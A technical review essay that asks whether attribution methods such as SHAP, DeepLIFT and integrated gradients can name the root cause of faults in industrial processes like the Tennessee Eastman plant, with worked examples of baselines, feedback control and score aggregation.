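# Whether SHAP, DeepLIFT and similar attribution methods find the root cause of industrial process faults

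## Process faults, monitoring models and what counts as a root cause

Fault diagnosis in the process industries means finding out why a plant is not running as it should. *Intelligent Condition Monitoring of Industrial Plants* (Ahang, Charter and colleagues, 2024) defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation from the plant's standard behaviour. A fault can be a sudden step, a slow drift or an intermittent disturbance, and if it is not corrected in time it can lead to a failure, which is a permanent interruption of the system's operation. Plant computers record dozens or hundreds of signals, and researchers now train machine-learning models on these records to raise an alarm when a fault occurs. The alarm does not include a reason, so many researchers add an attribution method such as SHAP or DeepLIFT, which divides the model's output among its input signals and gives each signal a score. Many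 of them then treat the signal with the highest score as the root cause of the fault.

Process variables are all the signals a plant records, both measurements, such as temperature and flow, and commands to actuators such as valves.

### Feedback control and the spread of a disturbance

In a continuous process, material flows through the equipment almost without interruption and becomes product in stages. Oil refineries, steelworks and many food and drug plants work this way. Automatic controllers keep the important quantities steady. A feedback controller compares a measurement with its set point, the value the operators want, and moves an actuator until the two agree. For example, it might adjust a cooling water valve to control the temperature of a reactor. The signal the controller sets is a manipulated variable, and the measurement it keeps at the set point is a controlled variable.

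This arrangement strongly affects diagnosis. MacGregor and Kourti (1995), in *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes*, point out that controllers compensate for a disturbance by adjusting other variables, which transfers the variation from the controlled variables to the manipulated ones. Suppose a reactor's cooling water arrives warmer than usual. Each litre carries away less heat, so the reactor temperature begins to rise and the controller opens the valve further. The temperature soon returns to its set point, and the lasting trace of the disturbance is a higher flow of water.

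A tutorial for statisticians, *The revised Tennessee Eastman process simulator as testbed for SPC and DoE*, works through this case on a simulated plant, with 144 hours of normal running followed by 108 hours with a step change in the temperature of the incoming water. One control chart combined five controlled variables. It crossed its limit only a few times, so an analyst relying on it alone might well have judged the plant healthy. A second chart, which combined the five manipulated variables of the same control loops, clearly exceeded its limit. Plots of the individual signals showed that the change was in the flow of reactor cooling water. The valve controlling that flow was working correctly, compensating for the change in water temperature.

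Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, write that material flows, energy balances and control loops govern how disturbances spread through a plant. A change in feed composition reaches one vessel after another downstream. A stream that is too hot warms whatever it exchanges heat with. A controller that keeps one variable steady may disturb others, because the extra steam or water it uses has its own effects. Many plants also recycle unreacted material, so a disturbance downstream can return to the reactor. Horch, Cox and Bonavita (2007), in *Peak performance*, an article about work at an Eastman chemical plant in Tennessee, write that recycle streams and heat integration turn a single source of variation into a site-wide disturbance. Thornhill, Bauer and Meaburn (2005), in *Cause and effect analysis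 of chemical processes*, describe secondary disturbances in remote parts of a plant. In their industrial case, the presence of a recycle caused the disturbance. They identified this cause from historical data and confirmed it with further tests on the plant.

By the time an alarm sounds, many process variables may have changed. Most of these are symptom variables, which changed because the fault spread to them or because a controller reacted.

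### Detectors and fault classifiers

Researchers mostly apply attribution methods to two kinds of model. A detector learns only from data from normal operation and raises an alarm when new data deviate from that pattern. A fault classifier learns from labeled examples of each fault and classifies new faults by type.

The classic detector uses principal component analysis (PCA). Write x for one sample, the values of n process variables at one moment, each scaled by its normal mean and spread. In normal operation these values do not vary freely. As MacGregor and Kourti put it, only a few underlying events drive a process at any time, and the many measurements are different reflections of them. PCA finds the few directions in which normal samples vary most, puts them side by side as the columns of a matrix P, and rebuilds each sample from those directions only:

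x̂ = P Pᵀ x

Whatever the reconstruction x̂ misses goes into the squared prediction error, or SPE:

SPE(x) = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²

The detector raises an alarm when SPE(x) exceeds a limit δ². Engineers set the limit from the SPE values of normal data, using either the observed distribution or a chi-squared approximation to it. About one normal sample in a hundred exceeds a 99% limit. The limit depends on which data are treated as normal, so engineers have to exclude any period when the process had problems.

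For example, two thermometers on the same pipe normally rise and fall together, so PCA with one component keeps the direction in which both move equally. If both read two standard deviations high, the sample is (2, 2), the reconstruction is also (2, 2) and SPE is 0. If only the first reads high, the sample is (2, 0), the reconstruction is (1, 1) and SPE is 1 + 1 = 2. SPE therefore measures how far the readings depart from their usual pattern, however large they are. To detect large movements that keep to the pattern, engineers also chart Hotelling's T². A number that a detector compares with a limit, such as SPE or T², is called a detection index, and SPE is the most common one in attribution studies.

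An autoencoder uses neural networks to do the same job as PCA. An encoder compresses the sample into a few numbers, a decoder reconstructs it, and training on normal data minimizes the difference between the sample and its reconstruction. The formula for SPE is the same. Unlike PCA, an autoencoder can model nonlinear relations between variables.

Since SPE is a sum with one term per variable, engineers could rank variables long before SHAP by drawing the terms as a bar chart, called a contribution plot. MacGregor and Kourti tried this on a simulated polyethylene reactor whose second zone was slowly fouling, or collecting deposits that hinder heat transfer. At the first fouled sample, the tallest bars were for the temperature of the mixture leaving that zone and the temperature of the coolant entering its jacket. The plant did not measure fouling, so an operator would have to infer a heat-transfer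 problem from the two temperatures, and then infer deposits from that problem. MacGregor and Kourti wrote that such plots narrow the search greatly but "will not unequivocally diagnose the cause". Later work has been less cautious. In *ABIGX*, a paper on explaining newer models, Zhuo, Qian and colleagues (2023) state that the variables with high contributions "are considered as the root cause of the anomaly", though their example is a faulty sensor, the case where treating a high contribution as the root cause is most plausible.

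A fault classifier computes one number for each type of fault, and usually one for normal operation, then chooses whichever has the largest number. Training raises the number for the true type and lowers the rest. An attribution method divides the number for one type among the process variables, whereas for a detector it would divide the SPE. A classifier needs many labelled examples of every fault it should recognise. Few plants have faults often enough, or of enough types, to provide them, which is one reason so much of this research uses simulators.

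### The Tennessee Eastman process

*A plant-wide industrial process control problem* (Downs and Vogel, 1993) presented a simulated chemical plant as a test case for control engineers. The plant has since become the standard test for fault diagnosis as well. Ahang and colleagues searched one database for machine-learning papers on condition monitoring that used it and found more than 450.

The plant makes two liquid products, G and H, from four gases, A, C, D and E. The main reactions, A + C + D → G and A + C + E → H, give off heat, and side reactions produce a byproduct, F. An inert gas, B, comes in with the feed. The five main units are a reactor, a condenser, a vapour-liquid separator, a compressor and a stripper. The reactor's output passes through the condenser into the separator. The compressor returns most of the vapour to the reactor, and a purge lets some of it out so that B and F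 do not build up. The liquid goes to the stripper, which removes leftover reactants before the product leaves. Feeds of A, D and E enter at the reactor, and another feed of A and C, known as stream 4, enters at the stripper.

In its base state, the reactor runs at 120.4 °C and 2,705 kPa. Without controllers, the plant soon drifts out of its permitted range and shuts down, so every data set from it records the process with controllers running. One widely used control scheme has nineteen feedback loops. Most faults therefore show up in valve positions as well as in temperatures and pressures.

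The simulator provides 41 measurements, XMEAS(1) to XMEAS(41), and 12 manipulated variables, XMV(1) to XMV(12). Many studies leave out XMV(12), the reactor's agitator speed, and use the remaining 52 variables. Of the measurements, 22 are continuous flows, pressures, levels and temperatures. The other 19 come from composition analysers, which take a sample every 6 or 15 minutes and deliver the result after a delay of the same length. A change in composition may therefore have moved several valves before an analyser registers it, so the order in which signals move does not reliably indicate where the fault began.

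Downs and Vogel defined 20 disturbances, which the literature calls IDV(1) to IDV(20) and treats as faults. (Some later work, including the review by Ahang and colleagues, counts 21.)

| Fault | What changes | How | Do the standard signals include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ratio of A to C in stream 4 | Step | No |
| 2 | Share of B in stream 4 | Step | No |
| 3, 9 | Temperature of the D feed | Step, random | No |
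| 4, 11 | Inlet temperature of the reactor cooling water | Step, random | No |
| 5, 12 | Inlet temperature of the condenser cooling water | Step, random | No |
| 6 | Loss of the A feed | Step | Yes, as a flow |
| 7 | Loss of pressure in the supply of C | Step | Only the flow of stream 4 |
| 8 | Composition of stream 4 | Random | No |
| 10 | Temperature of the C feed | Random | No |
| 13 | Speed of the reactions | Slow drift | No |
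| 14 | Reactor cooling-water valve | Sticking | Only the command to the valve |
| 15 | Condenser cooling-water valve | Sticking | Only the command to the valve |
| 16–18 | Heat exchange in the stripper, reactor and condenser | Random | No |
| 19 | Several valves, among them the compressor's recycle valve | Sticking | Only the commands and some flows |
| 20 | Unknown | Random | Unknown |

The original description listed faults 16 to 20 as unknown. *Revision of the Tennessee Eastman Process Model* (Bathelt, Ricker and Jelali, 2015) explained what faults 16, 17 and 18 do, based on the program code. The revised model also adds 32 outputs, including the feed temperatures, the inlet temperatures and flows of both cooling waters, and the composition of each feed. The original 41 measurements leave these out, but most attribution studies still use the original set.

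For more than half of the faults, the disturbed quantity is not among the standard signals, so no ranking of those signals can put it first. To judge whether a ranking is right, researchers have to choose a stand-in, and they do not always choose the same one. Faults 3, 9 and 15 pose a more basic problem because they hardly disturb the plant. The detector of Ammar Khodja and colleagues did little or no better than chance at distinguishing them from normal operation, with scores of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

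### Three meanings of "root cause"

Process faults can start in a plant's equipment, in its instruments or outside the plant. The textbook chapter *Process Monitoring* gives examples of all three, with fouled heat exchangers for equipment, sticking valves and inaccurate sensors for instruments, and a slowly drifting feed composition for outside sources. Studies of attribution methods use "root cause" to mean three different things, and an operator would respond differently to each.

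**When a sensor or actuator fails**, its own signal is the root-cause variable, the process variable at which the fault entered. That signal is among the variables being ranked, so a ranking can be right in the strict sense. The operator should stop relying on the instrument, take any controller that depends on it off automatic, and send a technician. Other readings can often confirm the fault beforehand. *Process Monitoring* describes two connected units in which the flows in and out fail to balance by 25% for one unit and −34% for the other, yet agree within 4% for the pair. A leak would upset the overall balance too, so the likely cause is a faulty flow meter on one of the two pipes between the units. Feedback control can hide such a fault. If a reactor thermometer reads five degrees too high, the controller cools the reactor until the *reading* is back at the set point. The recorded temperature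 then looks normal although the real one is five degrees too low, and the visible change is in the command to the cooling valve.

The root cause can be **a physical disturbance that nobody measures**, such as warmer cooling water, fouling or a change in the feed. Repairing instruments would not help, so the operator has to deal with the source (the cooling-water system, the feed supplier or the exchanger that needs cleaning) and may have to cut production in the meantime. A person can infer such a cause from the pattern of signals, as with the fouled polyethylene reactor, but an attribution method can only rank the variables it receives.

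**"Root cause" can mean the measured variable nearest to the disturbance.** For warmer reactor cooling water, this might be XMV(10), the command to the cooling-water valve. When researchers report that their method found the root-cause variable for such a fault, they mean a variable of this kind, which they chose as the label. The label directs the engineer to the right part of the plant, but acting on the valve itself could do harm. The valve is sound, and an operator who forced it back to its usual position would remove the extra cooling that keeps a heat-producing reaction under control.

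Faults that need different repairs can make the same variables prominent. In faults 4 and 11, the reactor's cooling water arrives at the wrong temperature but the valve works; in fault 14, the valve sticks. In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) scored the variables for all of these faults and found the same three prominent among the faults that act directly on the reactor: its temperature, the outlet temperature of its cooling water, and XMV(10). From these variables, an engineer can tell that the problem involves the reactor's cooling, but not whether to check the water supply or repair the valve. Gravanis and colleagues mostly claim only that attribution helps to find the affected subsystem. In *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes*, dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling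 (2025) go further and present SHAP rankings, together with causal graphs computed from the top ten variables, as "clear, actionable insights into fault origins".

Details differ from study to study, but in its plainest form the procedure has four steps:

1. Train a detector on normal data, or a fault classifier on labelled faults.
2. Compute an attribution score for every process variable in each sample from the fault period.
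3. Average each variable's scores over those samples (Gravanis and colleagues took the first 100 after the fault began).
4. Name the variable with the highest average as the root cause.

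## How SHAP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients score a variable

Step 2 of that procedure gives every process variable a number. To compute it, an attribution method needs a model output f, a sample x from the fault period and a baseline x′, a reference input that usually represents normal operation. The method divides the difference between the outputs at x and x′ among the variables. SHAP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients use different rules to divide it, and some engineers run them side by side. For example, Abboush, Ghannoum and Rausch applied integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two hybrids with SHAP to one network that diagnoses faults in car software (*An explainable hybrid deep learning-enabled intelligent fault detection and diagnosis approach*, 2026).

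A small function is enough to compare the rules:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

This is a single unit of a neural network. Its output stays at zero until the sum of its two inputs exceeds 1. The output is 2 for the sample (2, 1) and 0 for the baseline (0, 0), so the methods have a difference of 2 to divide between x₁ and x₂.

### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on it, with input variables as the players and the model's output as the winnings. The idea is to start at the baseline and switch the variables to their sample values one at a time. Each variable gets the change in output that its own switch produces. The result depends on the order of switching, so the Shapley value is the average over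 all orders. The example has two:

- If x₁ goes first, the output rises from 0 to f(2, 0) = 1, and x₁ gets 1. Switching x₂ then raises it to 2, and x₂ gets 1.
- If x₂ goes first, the output stays at f(0, 1) = 0, and x₂ gets 0. Switching x₁ then raises it to 2, and x₁ gets 2.

The averages are 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. For n variables, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

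The sum runs over every set S of variables that leaves out variable i. The term v(S) is the output when the variables in S have their sample values and all others are absent. The fraction is the share of orderings of the variables in which exactly those in S come before i.

Few models can run with an input missing, so SHAP substitutes a value for each absent variable. In the example, that value is the variable's baseline. SHAP software more often takes values from a set of normal samples and averages the model's outputs. Marginal SHAP ignores the absent variable's correlation with the known variables when choosing these values, while conditional SHAP takes it into account.

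With the 52 variables of the Tennessee Eastman process there are about 4.5 quadrillion sets S, so nobody computes the formula directly. Kernel SHAP, the estimation method that Lundberg and Lee proposed, works for any model:

1. Draw a limited number of sets S.
2. For each set, build an input from the sample values of the variables in S and filler values for the rest, and run the model on it.
3. Fit a linear model to the outputs, with one coefficient per variable, which counts only when that variable is in S.
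4. Use the coefficients as the scores.

The fit weights each set by

w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the linear model has to match the real one exactly at the baseline and at the sample. Among the other sets, those with very few or nearly all of the variables weigh most. In the example, the sets {x₁} and {x₂} each have weight ½ and outputs of 1 and 0. The fit therefore minimizes ½(1 − φ₁)² + ½(0 − φ₂)² subject to φ₁ + φ₂ = 2, and the solution is again 1.5 and 0.5. With more variables the scores are estimates, which improve as the number of sets grows.

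Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given way of filling in absent variables, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the output, an absent variable gets nothing, and a variable's score never falls when the model changes so that the variable contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They also asked 30 people to divide a sickness score between two symptoms and 52 people to divide a prize among three men. The most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with competing methods. These results support SHAP as a fair way to divide a number, but they don't show whether a fault began at the variable with the largest share.

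### DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP

An older way to score the inputs of a neural network is to take the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input. Gradients fail where the output is flat. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a network whose output grows with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays constant. When both inputs are 1, both gradients are zero, and resetting either input to 0 leaves the output unchanged, even though the two together raised it to its maximum. A fault classifier that gives one class a probability close to 1 has much the same problem, because its output is nearly flat there.

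Their method, DeepLIFT, replaces slopes with finite differences from the baseline. Write Δxᵢ for the difference between an input's sample and baseline values, and Δy for the corresponding difference in a unit further on. DeepLIFT works with multipliers, each of which is a contribution divided by the Δx that produced it:

1. Run the network on the sample and on the baseline, and record the difference at every unit.
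2. Where a unit computes a weighted sum, use the weights as the multipliers.
3. Where a unit applies a nonlinear function to a single input h, use Δy/Δh. This is the rescale rule.
4. Multiply the multipliers along each path from the output back to an input, and add the results over all paths.
5. Multiply each input's total by its Δxᵢ to get its score.

In the example, the weighted sum h = x₁ + x₂ − 1 goes from −1 at the baseline to 2 at the sample, so Δh = 3. The output goes from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 2/3. Both weights are 1, so x₁, which changes by 2, scores 2 × 2/3 = 1.33, and x₂, which changes by 1, scores 1 × 2/3 = 0.67. DeepLIFT runs the network on the baseline and the sample and then needs only one backward pass, whereas Kernel SHAP runs the model once for every set it draws.

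The rescale rule can give a score of zero to a variable that matters. For example, if a network computes the smaller of two inputs and the baseline is zero, the rule gives the whole score to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately and splits the score equally between the two inputs in this example. However, RevealCancel can assign scores to noise that the rescale rule would suppress.

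DeepLIFT scores also depend on how a network is built. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes two networks that give the same output for every input but subtract a constant at different layers. At the input (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), DeepLIFT's rescale rule scores the two inputs 1.5 and −0.5 in one network and 2 and −1 in the other. Training can end at either version by chance, so an engineer who retrains a detector might get different scores even if the new model gives the same outputs as the old one.

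Deep SHAP combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values. It computes Shapley values for small components of the network, where they are easy to find, and passes them backward by DeepLIFT's multipliers. Lundberg and Lee used the average input as the baseline. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, showed that one average baseline is wrong for nonlinear models. The correct procedure is to score the sample against many baselines separately and then average the scores:

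φ(x) = (1/|D|) × Σ φ(x, b), summed over all baselines b in the set D

The result is still an approximation. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classifies both DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP as biased estimators, because their layer-by-layer rules are only locally correct. Using more baselines does not remove this bias, which in the example is the difference between DeepLIFT's 1.33 and the exact Shapley value of 1.5.

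### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a method that uses ordinary gradients but collects them along the whole way from the baseline to the sample:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from x′ to x. The integral is the average slope along that line, and a variable's score is that average times the distance the variable moves. In the example, the input at α is (2α, α) and the weighted sum is 3α − 1. The sum is negative for the first third of the line, so the output is flat and the slope is 0. After that, the slope is 1 for both variables. The average slope is 2/3, and the scores are 1.33 and 0.67.

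These equal the DeepLIFT scores because, with a single unit, the average slope is Δy/Δh. In deeper networks the two methods can differ. Integrated gradients depend only on the function, not on how a network computes it, so they give 1.5 and −0.5 for both of the equivalent networks above. Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to get within 5% of the integral.

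Sundararajan and colleagues also give a case where integrated gradients and Shapley values disagree. Suppose a production rate equals the scarcer of two feeds, min(x₁, x₂), and the feeds go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). x₁ is the scarcer feed all along the straight line between these points, so integrated gradients gives it the full score of 1 and gives x₂ 0. The Shapley values are ½ each, because raising either feed alone leaves the rate at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer. They argued that a short list of axioms singles out the straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, but that other sets of axioms do single out the method.

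### What it means that the scores add up

All three methods divide the same total:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

When SHAP uses many baselines, the last term is the average output over them. The equation is a good check on the computation, because if the scores don't add up to the total, there are too few integration points or there is a programming error.

The equation allows the total to be divided in different ways. The pairs (1.5, 0.5) and (1.33, 0.67) both add up to 2, and so would (0, 2). A score is also not the amount by which the output would fall if the variable went back to normal. In the example, resetting x₁ alone gives f(0, 1) = 0, a fall of 2, though its Shapley value is 1.5. Resetting x₂ alone gives f(2, 0) = 1, a fall of 1, though its Shapley value is 0.5. A score of 75% therefore does not mean that repairing the variable would remove 75% of the alarm.

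The freedom in dividing the total also affects rankings on plant data. Gravanis and colleagues scored the same Tennessee Eastman classifier with integrated gradients and SHAP. For fault 11, a random variation in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, both methods put the same two variables far ahead of the rest. Integrated gradients ranked XMV(10), the command to the cooling-water valve, above the reactor temperature, with normalized scores of 5.01 and 4.34. SHAP reversed the order, with 4.00 for the valve command and 5.74 for the temperature. For fault 8, a random variation in the composition of stream 4, the leading variables with SHAP were the compressor's work and the outlet temperature of the separator's cooling water, while those with integrated gradients were two variables of the reactor's cooling system. The classifier recognized both faults with 99% accuracy, so poor classification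 does not explain the disagreement.

### Choosing the baseline in a plant

Moving the baseline changes the scores even when the model and the sample stay the same. For the example function and the sample (2, 1):

| Baseline | Output to divide | Shapley values | DeepLIFT and integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.33 and 0.67 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 and 1 |

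The variables tie with the second baseline, and x₂ comes first with the third. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For a fault, the natural answer is normal operation. If the variables are scaled as for PCA, the all-zeros baseline that software often uses by default is the average normal state.

Many plants have several normal states because they run at high and low load, make different grades of product or switch between summer and winter settings. The average of two operating modes may be a state in which the plant never runs. If a plant normally processes either 10 or 20 tonnes an hour, the average is 15, and the scores for a fault at 20 tonnes will partly reflect the difference in load. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero. An average baseline may well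 fail this check if the detector has learned the two modes separately, because the detector will classify the average as abnormal.

A baseline from the wrong mode can even reverse a diagnosis. All three methods give a score of zero to any variable whose sample value equals its value in a single baseline, since the variable has not moved. Take the two thermometers on one pipe from the discussion of SPE, whose detector computes SPE = (x₁ − x₂)²/2. The plant moves from low load, where both read 0, to high load, where both should read 2. The first thermometer sticks at its old value, so the sample is (0, 2) and SPE is 2. The scores depend entirely on the baseline:

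| Baseline | Score of the stuck thermometer | Score of the sound thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| Low load, (0, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Average of the two loads, (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| High load, (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |

Only the high-load baseline identifies the faulty instrument. Scoring against both loads and averaging the results, as Deep SHAP does, gives both readings a score of 1, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The readings alone cannot show which thermometer is faulty, because a plant still at low load with a faulty second thermometer would produce the same sample. An engineer has to get the current mode from another source, such as the production schedule or a flow meter.

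Because of the same property, a biased thermometer scores zero in any model if a controller has brought its reading back to the set point and the baseline is at that set point.

Chen and colleagues met the corresponding problem in medicine when they explained a network's prediction of a 74-year-old man's risk of death. Age and sex had high scores when the baseline was the general population. When the baseline was other older men, the influence of sex disappeared, age scored lower and physical activity scored much higher. They recommend clustering the data and using the sample's own cluster as the baseline, which for a plant would mean normal data from the current operating mode.

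*Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling* (Sipple, 2020) describes a fault detector for equipment in office buildings, where thermostats have separate modes for occupied and empty rooms. The system has monitored more than 15,000 devices in 145 buildings. It trains a neural network to separate real readings from random ones, then uses integrated gradients to explain the network's output against the nearest normal point. This avoids using an artificial average as the baseline, but the nearest normal point need not be the state the equipment would have been in without the fault. In the stuck thermometer example, if the plant also passes through intermediate loads, the nearest normal point is (1, 1), and the two variables get equal scores.

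The number of baselines also matters. In *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, Idé and Abe (2023) computed Shapley values for one unusual record in a data set of Boston house prices, using ten random draws of 100 baseline records each. Across the draws, the standard deviation of the score for the number of rooms was larger than the score itself.

### Choosing the output to explain

A fault classifier computes a raw number for each class, called a logit, and converts it into a probability. Shrikumar and colleagues advise explaining the logit, because probabilities level off near 1. In their example, a probability depends on x₁ + x₂ and is 0.5 when both are zero. If x₁ is 50 and x₂ is 0, the probability is almost exactly 1, and x₁ gets the whole rise of 0.5 as its score. If both are 100, the probability is still almost exactly 1, so x₁ and x₂ get 0.25 each, even though x₁ has doubled.

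Even a logit is meaningful only relative to the logits of the other classes. If a high reactor temperature adds 3 to the logit for a warm cooling-water supply and 3 to the logit for a sticking valve, it strongly favors both faults over normal operation but doesn't help choose between them. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore subtract a variable's average contribution over all classes from its contribution to each class. To find which pixels make a handwritten digit an 8 rather than a 3, they ranked pixels by the difference between their scores for the two digits. An engineer could rank process variables the same way to compare two candidate faults.

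For a detector, the output is usually a detection index, and for SPE computed by PCA the scores have a simple form. If the baseline x′ is a state that PCA reconstructs perfectly, Shapley values with that single baseline and integrated gradients both equal

φᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)

The score is the variable's distance from the baseline multiplied by its reconstruction error. An ordinary contribution plot shows only the square of the reconstruction error, so it has two equal bars for the earlier sample (2, 0), whose reconstruction is (1, 1). The attribution scores are 2 × 1 = 2 and 0 × (−1) = 0, which correctly single out the first thermometer. The improvement comes entirely from the baseline, as the example of the stuck thermometer shows.

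Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, was motivated by the same weakness of contribution plots, that a large error in one variable may stem from another. Takeishi computed Shapley values of SPE with a conditional method and tested them on car specifications with 11 variables per car. In each of 957 trials, Takeishi replaced one value with the largest value of that variable in the test data. Shapley values identified the altered variable more often than the raw errors did. In one trial, Takeishi altered the car's weight, but the largest raw error was in engine size.

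The results are less clear for other detectors. *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2020) compared several attribution methods, including integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP, on several kinds of detector. Its proposed method was fairly stable but sometimes failed where the others did well, and the paper suggests combining the methods.

These methods can also score how much each variable contributes to a model's error. Chen and colleagues took a model that predicts death from health records and changed body weight from kilograms to pounds in part of the test data, an error similar to a miscalibrated sensor in a plant. Scores for the model's output barely showed the change. Scores for its loss, a measure of how wrong each prediction is, revealed it among people who had died, but not clearly among the others. Computing the loss requires the correct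 answer, which is available for a model that predicts a measured quantity but not for a fault classifier in service.

### When the alarm is a deviation from a prediction

Some monitoring systems predict one variable from the others, such as a reactor's temperature from its feeds and cooling flow, and raise an alarm when the measurement is too far from the prediction. Idé and Abe proved that Shapley values, integrated gradients and LIME give the same input scores however large that gap is. (LIME fits a linear model to the outputs at random points close to the sample and uses the coefficients as scores.) If the model predicts 120 °C, the scores are the same whether the measurement is an unremarkable 121 °C or a dangerous 140 °C.

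This is obvious if the engineer explains f(x), since y does not appear in it. The result also holds for the deviation itself, F(x, y) = f(x) − y, and the proofs are short:

- **Integrated gradients** use the slope of F with respect to each input. Subtracting y does not change the slope, so it equals the slope of f.
- **Shapley values** use differences between outputs with and without a variable. Both outputs contain −y, which cancels.
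- **LIME** fits a linear model with an intercept. The intercept absorbs −y, and the coefficients stay the same.

Idé and Abe restrict the result to regression, where a model predicts a number that the plant also measures. They exclude classification and unsupervised detection, the two settings that most studies of process faults use.

The proof does not apply to attributions of SPE. It assumes that y enters only as a subtracted constant. In SPE, each measurement is both an input and the value that the reconstruction should match, and the index squares the difference between the two. The formula for φᵢ above contains the reconstruction error xᵢ − x̂ᵢ, so the scores do respond to the deviation. The theorem is therefore not evidence against using SHAP on autoencoders or PCA detectors.

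Squaring the deviation in the regression setting also takes it outside the theorem, but if f is linear and y stays fixed, the variables keep the same ranking by size of score. The scores for (f(x) − y)² are then the scores for f(x) multiplied by one common factor, which depends on the deviation. SPE differs because it combines many reconstruction errors, one for each variable.

As an alternative, Idé and Abe propose likelihood compensation, which Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021) had introduced in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*. It looks for the smallest correction δ to the inputs that would make the measurement unsurprising. For a single sample, it minimizes

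[y − f(x + δ)]² / 2σ² + (λ/2) Σ δᵢ² + ν Σ |δᵢ|

Here σ is the normal size of the prediction error. The first term rewards corrections that bring the prediction close to y. The other two penalize large corrections and push small ones to exactly zero, with strengths λ and ν that the user sets. Each variable's score is its correction δᵢ. If f(x) = 3x and x = 1, the prediction is 3. Ignoring the penalties, the correction is +1 for a measurement of 6 and −1 for a measurement of 0. A Shapley value would be the same in both cases. The method needs no baseline or training data.

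Idé and Abe tested all the methods on a wave-shaped function, at two points with the same inputs but different measurements, +1 and −1. Only likelihood compensation scored the two points differently. On real data the rankings were closer than the theorem might suggest. Idé and Abe took the five most unusual records in each of three data sets and compared the top quarter of variables under each method. Likelihood compensation's average overlap was 67% to 80% with Shapley values and 80% to 100% with LIME. The reason is clear in a linear model, where likelihood compensation ranks variables on the same scale by the size of their coefficients, as LIME does, whatever the deviation. The deviation determines the sign and size of the corrections, and how many of them are not zero. The true causes in these data sets are unknown, so the overlap measures agreement between methods, not correctness.

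Likelihood compensation was built for an office building in India, where a commercial tool predicted electricity use from 12 weather and time variables. Idé and Abe report that experts found the results useful. In a plant, however, the faulty instrument may be the one that measures y. The method only corrects inputs, so it would then search for corrections to accurate ones. Idé and Abe accept that when y is wrong by more than the assumed error, the problem is "ill-posed" for any attribution method.

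## From scores on many samples to one named variable

With 52 process variables and a fault period of 100 samples, an attribution method produces 5,200 scores, but the operator wants one name. Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *An Order-Invariant and Interpretable Hierarchical Dilated Convolution Neural Network*, write the usual reduction as two formulas:

Φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ φᵢ(xⱼ), summed over the samples j = 1 to n

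γ = the variable i with the largest Φᵢ

Here φᵢ(xⱼ) is the score of variable i for sample j, Φᵢ is the average of those scores over the samples, and γ is the variable identified as the root cause. The study used these formulas with Deep SHAP and a fault classifier for the Tennessee Eastman process. Other studies use absolute scores, choose the samples differently or rescale the scores first, and any of these choices can change which variable is identified.

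### Signed and absolute averages

Li and colleagues keep the signs. In a fault classifier, a negative score means that a variable's reading lowered the number for the fault. Suppose one variable scores +3, −3, +3 and −3 in four samples, and another scores +1 in all four:

| Average | Alternating variable | Steady variable |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of absolute values | 3 | 1 |

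The signed mean puts the steady variable first, and the absolute mean puts the alternating one first. Both calculations are correct. The signed mean gives the net effect on the output over the period, and the absolute mean gives the typical size of the effect in one sample.

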